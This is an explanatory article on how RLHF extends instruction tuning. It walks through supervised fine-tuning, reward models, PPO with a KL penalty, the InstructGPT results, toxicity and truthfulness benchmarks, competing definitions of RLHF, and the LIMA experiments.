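# How RLHF extends instruction tuning

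## From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant.

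Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model further on requests paired with good answers, so that it imitates the answers. The classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, starts with instruction tuning and adds two stages: learning from people's judgements which answers are better, and adjusting the model to produce more answers of that kind. How RLHF extends instruction tuning therefore depends on what these two stages add to imitation.

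### What a base model does with a question

A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. This is a sensible prediction, since quiz questions on the web often come in lists. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a longer example. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with the correct answer, George W. Bush, but goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

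GPT-3, the OpenAI base model behind InstructGPT, behaved the same way. Fortune (2022) reported that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might just produce more phrases like it. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model continues the text as if it were on a random webpage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog and got three more story assignments in French. They hand-picked such prompts to illustrate the failure, but GPT-3 still answered another of them, a question about a piece of code, about half the time. So a base model often has the ability to respond correctly, but it is hard to get it to do so reliably.

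OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards predicting internet text, not doing a user's task safely. The same gap affects truthfulness, because a false answer can be likely under the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such an answer an "imitative falsehood". When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror. The largest, which had learned human writing better, including its superstitions, answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

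Models also learn abusive language from their training text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) had GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, continue each of many harmless half-sentences 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 0.48. It fell to 0.23 after further training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.77 after further training on toxic ones. Partly because the non-toxic documents had worked so well, the researchers also examined the web pages GPT-2 was trained on and found a significant amount of toxic text.

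### Instruction tuning step by step

Instruction tuning uses a dataset of instructions, each paired with a good response. People or other models write these responses, called demonstrations, for the model being trained to imitate.

Software first writes each pair into a fixed layout called the chat template. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and label its role: system for background instructions, user for the person's request, and assistant for the model's reply. In an example from the RLHF Book, the system message is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The layout ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the message. It learns to stop by learning to produce that closing marker.

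The model reads the whole layout, but developers usually compute the loss (the number that training reduces) only on the tokens of the response. Practitioners call this masking the prompt, and it means the model practices answering requests but not writing them. For conversations with several turns, developers compute the loss on either every assistant message or only the last one.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated response and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on one pair is

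$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term in the sum uses the probability the model gives to a demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. The sum below uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

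| Response token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| closing marker | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Adding the token losses corresponds to multiplying the token probabilities, so lowering the total loss from 3.91 to 0.38 means raising the probability of the whole response from 2% to 68%.

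Pretraining uses the same formula without the mask. Apart from the data, the main difference is that instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments to the model. OLMo 2, an open model, had a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in instruction tuning. Even so, the model's behavior changes quickly. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model starts out rambling and repeating its prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that end where they should.

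### Where the examples came from

Researchers in language processing had already built hundreds of labelled datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. In 2021, three groups created the first instruction data by rewriting some of these datasets as instructions. Each group wanted to know whether a model trained on some tasks could perform others from a description alone.

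In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the instructions that dataset builders had written for their paid crowdworkers. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. A model given these instructions did 19% better on unseen tasks than one without them.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. A template might ask whether a film review is positive, but up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a review. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on all clusters but one and tested it on the remaining cluster. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

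When Wei and colleagues trained a model on inputs and outputs without instructions, performance on unseen tasks dropped substantially, so the wording of the requests had contributed to the improvement. Instruction tuning barely helped on tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence, and it made models of eight billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks.

The third collection, built for T0 by Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, relied on volunteers. After an open call, 36 contributors wrote most of its 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The 11-billion-parameter T0 model matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size. This suggests that the model size at which instruction tuning starts to help is not fixed. It does not contradict the FLAN result on small models, because Wei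 and colleagues tested nothing between 8 and 68 billion parameters and T0 has a different architecture.

Like academic benchmarks, all three collections favoured tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's customers more often wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of prompts in the sample that Ouyang and colleagues categorised, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired some 40 contractors to write answers by hand for a demonstration set of about 13,000 prompts. Most of the wider prompt pool came from customers. Human raters scored GPT-3 tuned on these demonstrations higher than GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 data, though each of the academic sets supplied about a million examples. The comparison somewhat favoured the demonstrations, since the test prompts came from the same source as the contractors' training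 prompts, but it also shows that instruction tuning works best on requests like those in its examples.

Models have since taken over much of the answer writing. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining), Lambert describes strong models as the main source of answers, with people still needed for unfamiliar or specialised work.

### What a demonstration can and cannot express

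A model learns more than format by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user wanted even when the prompt was unclear, and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. The model can learn to be courteous, admit ignorance or refuse a request this way, but only if someone writes examples of these behaviours.

A demonstration, though, shows only one good answer. In *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Yang points out that creative tasks have no single right answer, and that the loss penalises all token-level mistakes equally although some are much worse than others. In the Paris example, "Paris" has probability 0.80 after training, which leaves 0.20 for other openings. The loss is 0.22 whether the remainder goes to "The", which could start an equally good sentence, or to "Lyon", which is wrong. A full stop with probability 0.10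 would add 2.30 to the loss, the same amount as "Paris" did before training.

The loss also has no term for bad answers. Natural Instructions' task descriptions list things to avoid and include 2.2 negative examples on average, but the model receives these as context, and the target is still a correct output. Training lowers the probability of bad answers only indirectly. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated answer leaves less for all the others, including good ones.

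### Comparisons, policies and KL divergence

Comparisons supply the missing contrast between better and worse responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other says something vague about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The person can recognise the better answer without being able to write it. Yang's reason for asking people to choose between answers instead of rating them is that individual ratings are noisy and badly calibrated, while pairwise choices can be more reliable. However, a choice alone does not record why the person preferred one answer, by how much, or whether either was good.

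The classic pipeline for training on such judgements uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. According to Lambert, instruction tuning updates the model token by token to imitate a specific text, while RLHF works on complete responses and also trains the model on what to avoid.

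The rewards come from a learned score that only approximates human judgement, and a policy can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then average over responses drawn from the policy. If only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

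$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward.

### Measuring toxicity: RealToxicityPrompts

To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model under test continues it. Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, gives the continuation a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that it is toxic. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful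 or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt. One measure is the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts. The other is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. For GPT-3, that share was 0.87 on toxic prompts and 0.50 on non-toxic ones. Both measures depend only on the highest-scoring continuation of each prompt, so they are a poor guide to a typical reply.

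An instruction placed before the prompt, like today's system messages, can change how toxic a model's output is. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models with an instruction to be respectful and with no instruction, and InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only with the instruction. A toxicity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what instruction the model was given.

Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers such as Perspective overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Perspective's scores correlated with the researchers' judgements at 0.65 on a sample of GPT-2's output, compared with 0.83 on web text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that a later version of Perspective gave the same continuations lower toxicity scores, so scores from different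 years are not comparable. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the original test.

### Measuring truthfulness: TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When writing 437 of them, they also discarded drafts that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This biases the benchmark against GPT-3, which matters when comparing a tuned GPT-3 with the original.

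An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. The benchmark therefore has a stricter measure, true and informative, which also requires the answer to reduce the uncertainty raised by the question. GPT-3 with its most helpful prompt gave true answers to 58% of questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. An increase in the share of true answers alone may mean only that a model has learned to hedge.

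The main test has the model generate a full sentence, which is graded by people or by a second model trained on their grades. The multiple-choice version comes in more than one form. Lin and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers, without showing it the list. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, shows the model lettered options and checks which letter it picks. Neither form requires the model to compose an answer, so a multiple-choice score cannot replace a score on generated answers.

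Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how truthful a model is. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) acknowledged that their original answer options could inflate scores, because a model might find the true answer by spotting the odd one out. They now recommend a version with two options per question. They also report that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, whereas in 2021 the largest models tended to do worst.

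## The view that RLHF contains instruction tuning and adds two stages

One common view is that RLHF is a superset of instruction tuning, because its classic pipeline starts with instruction tuning and then adds the two preference stages. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built in this order, asking people to judge the models from each stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later survey, also describes OpenAI's RLHF as a three-stage workflow that begins with supervised fine-tuning.

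The claim that RLHF contains instruction tuning can refer to the training procedure, the mathematics of the training objective, or the finished model's abilities. It is clearly true of InstructGPT's procedure, true of the mathematics under one condition, and only partly true of the finished model's abilities.

### Demonstrations, rankings and bare prompts

OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which did not follow them. Contractors therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses people described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers who tried this model in the Playground, OpenAI's test page, then supplied most of the prompts for the later work.

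Ouyang and colleagues divided the prompts into three training sets, one for each stage.

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Each row involves less human work than the one before. Contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts, only ranked the models' answers for 33,000, and did nothing for the last 31,000, for which the reward model scored the answers. The figure for instruction tuning also overstates how much distinct writing went into it, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens on contractors' prompts and 88 on customers'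 prompts.

### Turning rankings into a score

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The new layer produces a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model so that the responses people preferred get higher scores than the ones they rejected.

Write $y_w$ for the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ for the other. With $K$ ranked responses to a prompt there are $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, and the loss is the average over them:

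$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that a person will prefer the first response. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If the responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the person preferred the first response and 1.31 if they preferred the second, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

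Many choices together carry some information about how much better one response is than another, which a single choice does not record. If people pick one kind of answer over another in 73% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1, and a more lopsided split makes the best difference larger.

However, comparisons identify rewards only relative to one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

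Ranking produces many comparisons with little effort. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties. When they first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned the training examples too closely to judge new ones well) in a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also reduced computation, since the model scores each of nine responses once and the software then calculates the 36 differences.

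The reward model had six billion parameters, and the researchers used it for policies of every size because training a 175-billion-parameter version could be unstable. To see whether such a model would generalise to other people, they also trained versions on some contractors' rankings and tested them on other contractors' rankings. These versions predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time for the new contractors, compared with 72.4% for those whose rankings were in the training data. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model had little room to do better.

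### Reinforcement learning against the score

The last stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The software draws a customer's prompt at random, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Another network, the value function, starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict the score. PPO makes the tokens of a response more likely when the response scores above this prediction and less likely when it scores below. It also limits each update. For InstructGPT, once a token's probability had moved about 20% from its value when the policy generated the response, PPO gave no further incentive to move it in that direction.

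InstructGPT's run covered 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds of writing and updating. Each prompt got about eight responses over the whole run.

The policy $\pi$ that training looks for maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. In the first average, $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the policy's response to it, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen instruction-tuned model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the KL divergence from the previous section. Suppose a response scores 1.5 and the policy makes it $e^5$ (about 150) times as likely as the SFT model does. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which leaves a net reward of 1.4.

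In the second average, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text. This term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and its weight, $\gamma$, was 27.8. The term is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, so even the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT included some imitation, of web text rather than demonstrations.

Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because PPO without it damaged abilities the model already had. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 69.8 when it saw worked examples in the prompt. The SFT model scored 65.9, the model trained with plain PPO scored 52.0, and the model trained with PPO and the pretraining term scored 69.9. On DROP, where the questions require some arithmetic, the four models scored 35.3, 35.9, 27.8 and 33.3, in the same order. The researchers called such losses an "alignment tax". They also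 tried to prevent them with a stronger KL penalty, but in a small model even a hundred times the usual $\beta$ did not restore the lost performance.

These scores are evidence against the strongest version of the superset claim, because a pipeline can include instruction tuning and still produce a model that can't do everything the instruction-tuned model could. Raters preferred the answers from plain PPO, even though it made the model clearly worse at answering questions about a passage. Adding the pretraining term reversed most of this decline, but the three-stage summary omits that term.

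### What the preference stages take from instruction tuning

In the superset view, instruction tuning does more than come before the other two stages. In InstructGPT's design, those preference stages use the instruction-tuned model in four ways.

Instruction tuning supplies RLHF with responses to rank. Most of the responses that contractors compared came from SFT models, and some from models already trained with PPO. If a base model answers a request with three more requests, a rater has little worth comparing. RLHF's dependence on the instruction-tuned model can weaken over time, because developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy, train a new reward model and run PPO again, whereas instruction tuning on a fixed set of demonstrations has no such loop.

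The SFT model is also the starting point for the reward model in the paper's main description, where the researchers replace its last layer. According to the appendix, however, they started the final reward model from a version of GPT-3 tuned on public question-answering and classification datasets, mostly for "historical reasons". They found similar results when they started from the SFT model or from plain GPT-3, so the reward model could have done without instruction tuning.

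The policy's dependence is more serious because PPO learns only from responses that the policy writes, so a policy that rarely answers the question will rarely earn a reward for answering it. Lambert says more generally that RLHF needs a strong starting point and cannot solve every problem alone. Ouyang and colleagues tried starting models trained with one or two passes over the demonstrations and different amounts of pretraining text. The choice made little difference, although a mix with 10% pretraining text did best. But every starting model they describe was trained on the demonstrations at least once, so the experiment doesn't show how well PPO would have worked from plain GPT-3.

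Finally, the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the instruction-tuned model. The researchers varied the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, and had people rate the results. Ratings were best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor with no penalty and at $\beta = 2$, where the policy could barely change.

The later stages also influenced instruction tuning. The loss on held-back demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a sign to stop training. Yet further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the outputs. The researchers made 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final SFT model. The model that represents instruction tuning alone in their comparisons had therefore already benefited from the preference data. PPO started from a different model, which was trained for only two passes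 over the demonstrations.

### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution if one leaves out the pretraining term, and the solution gives the word "superset" a mathematical meaning. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. The quantity to maximise is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} \right].$$

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each SFT probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

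$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the sum, the SFT probabilities cancel and the whole expression becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

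The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the SFT model with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable response has the lowest score. At $\beta = 1$ the factors are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives weights of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to 2.15, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the new probabilities. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$.

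| $\beta$ | Response scoring 0 | Response scoring 1 | Response scoring 2 | Average reward | KL divergence from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (SFT model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At $\beta = 1$ the best response is still not the most likely, because its probability under the SFT model is so low. At $\beta = 0.5$ its probability is two-thirds. As $\beta$ grows, every factor approaches 1 and the policy approaches the SFT model, so the result of instruction tuning is one extreme of the range of policies that the RLHF objective can produce. The arbitrary zero point of the reward scale does not affect the policy, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights and their sum by the same amount.

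This formal superset claim holds only if the reference model is the instruction-tuned one. The formula works with any reference model. If the reference were the base model, a large $\beta$ would return the base model, and instruction tuning would not appear in the formula at all. RLHF contains instruction tuning in this sense because OpenAI chose the instruction-tuned model as the reference when it designed the pipeline.

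The formula also shows a limit on what the preference stages can add. A response with zero probability under the SFT model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, because zero times any factor is zero. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, but very unlikely responses have nearly the same problem. At $\beta = 1$, a response with a probability of one in a billion would need a reward about 21 points higher to become as likely as a near-certain one. PPO would also have to sample it, and a run of 256,000 responses probably never would. The policy changes as it trains, so it may reach some rare responses gradually, but only if the intermediate responses also earn higher rewards.

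The exact solution is the policy that maximizes the objective, and a training run may end far from it. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, one extra point of reward would multiply a response's odds against another by $e^{50}$, a number with 22 digits, but a run that stops after 500 rounds need not come close to that. Other evidence suggests that RLHF policies tend to stay close to the initial policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2022 study at Anthropic trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Small adjustments produce this pattern because the reward gained grows with the size of the adjustment, while the KL divergence grows with its square. The survey infers that most of the training consists of modest changes to the initial policy. So for most of the run,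 "extension" is a fair description of what the preference stages do to the instruction-tuned model.

### What people preferred at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors liked GPT-3's answers least. They liked its answers more when the prompt began with text meant to make it follow instructions, which the researchers had chosen using the reward model. They preferred the SFT model's answers to both, and liked those of the models trained with PPO best. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same order.

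The best-known results compare the two ends of this ranking. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with its helpful opening text 71% of the time (±4 points). They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. All these figures measure the entire pipeline, so they don't isolate the contribution of the two added stages. The demonstrations had already improved the model before those stages began.

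InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. It would have won about half if the preference stages had added nothing that people cared about, so the gain over instruction tuning alone was substantial.

Against the same SFT model, the GPT-3 models tuned on FLAN and T0 data won 29.8% and 26.8% of the time. InstructGPT beat them 78% and 79% of the time in direct comparisons. These last two figures reflect a change of data as well as a change of method, so they don't measure the effect of RLHF alone. The SFT model used the same method as the FLAN model and still won about 70% of their comparisons. Better-chosen demonstrations therefore produced a win rate about as high as the two extra stages did.

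Even the 73.4% could partly reflect the choice of training prompts. The test prompts came from customers, but contractors had written 89% of the prompts in the instruction-tuning set. Customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the prompts for PPO. The preference stages therefore added more prompts, closer to those in the test, as well as a new kind of feedback. The natural control would be a model tuned on written answers to the same 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked answers, but Ouyang and colleagues report no such model. Their result shows that the two stages improved InstructGPT, but not how much of the improvement came from the comparisons themselves. Overall preference is also only one measure, and InstructGPT's toxicity and truthfulness scores did not consistently track it.

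The preference stages needed far more computing than instruction tuning did. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took 60, about twelve times as much. PPO needs more because it has to generate new answers, score them, and compare the policy with the reference model while also training a value function, whereas instruction tuning only processes existing answers. PPO can also be unstable. In the smaller models, every run without the pretraining term diverged once the learning rate passed a certain level. The PPO run still took less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3, though these figures exclude human labour.

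Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF does more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. Their evidence is that the small InstructGPT beat full-size GPT-3. Both demonstrations and comparisons contributed to that result, so "RLHF" here has to mean the whole pipeline.

### Two meanings of "RLHF"

The same paper also uses "RLHF" in a narrower sense. Its abstract describes first tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations, then using RLHF to "further fine-tune this supervised model". By that wording, RLHF begins after instruction tuning has finished.

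Both meanings of "RLHF" are still in use. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that the basic RLHF pipeline has three steps, the first of which is training a model that can follow users' questions. A page later he divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. Here RLHF is separate from instruction tuning and belongs to preference fine-tuning, along with methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a three-stage pipeline, then use "two-stage RLHF" to mean the reward model and the policy optimisation. *RLSR* (2025), which proposes a different source of reward, counts the same two stages and places them after supervised fine-tuning.

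Some recent usage is narrower still. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses "RLHF" only for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. Its developers used a ready-made reward model and a public set of prompts, and collected no new human judgements. RLHF in this sense is a single stage that relies on human feedback other people gathered earlier for another purpose.

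Writers who explain RLHF and instruction tuning to newcomers often present them as separate techniques. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces RLHF as an alternative to supervised learning on instructions. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023), a philosopher's account of how developers try to make language models safe, describes RLHF in four steps: developers collect prompts that might provoke bad behaviour, have people compare the model's responses, train a reward model, and apply reinforcement learning. None of these steps involves writing demonstrations. Millière treats instruction tuning as a separate method that developers often use before RLHF but can also use instead of it. For example, they can tune a model on answers written by a different model that has been through RLHF. The tuned model picks up some of the effects of RLHF purely by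 imitation. This is nearly the reverse of the view that RLHF contains instruction tuning.

History also supports the narrower meaning, because learning from comparisons began in a setting with no instructions to follow. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of play to train software agents to play Atari games. Lambert treats this work as the main source of the method.

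RLHF contains instruction tuning by definition if the term means the whole InstructGPT pipeline, since the pipeline's first step is instruction tuning. The claim is false if the term means only the preference stages, which learn from rankings and scores and don't imitate demonstrations. Those stages usually need an instruction-tuned model to work on, but the tuning itself happens before them.

When someone credits RLHF with an improvement, the right baseline depends on what they mean by RLHF. If they mean the whole pipeline, the baseline is the base model, and InstructGPT's win rate against it is 85%. If they mean only the preference stages, the baseline is the SFT model, and the win rate is 73%.

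## The view that instruction tuning does nearly all the work

InstructGPT beat its own instruction-tuned model in 73% of comparisons, but better-chosen demonstrations had produced a margin about as large. Good enough demonstrations might therefore make the preference stages unnecessary. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023, when many companies doubted that they needed RLHF.

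The view combines two claims. The first is that a language model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, so later training only has to bring them out. The second is that imitating demonstrations is enough to bring them out, so learning from comparisons adds little. Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the second, because even if tuning only selects among things the base model can already do, comparisons might select better than demonstrations.

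### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the first claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means all the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Web text already includes helpful answers among many other kinds of writing, and tuning teaches the model to produce that kind. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

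To test this view, Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without any preference training. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit forum and 50 examples from a successor to Natural Instructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

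Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

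Those four systems had different base models from LIMA, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of tuning. LIMA shared a base model with one competitor, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples, and usually gave better answers. That result suggests that a few careful demonstrations work better than many ordinary ones. It doesn't show whether training on comparisons would have helped, because neither model was trained on any. The missing test would compare LIMA with a copy of itself that had also been through the preference stages.

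Other experiments in the paper support the claim about pretraining more directly. Training a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training data included no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model often lost track of long ones. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. A model could hardly learn to converse from 30 examples unless it had already learned most of that skill in pretraining.

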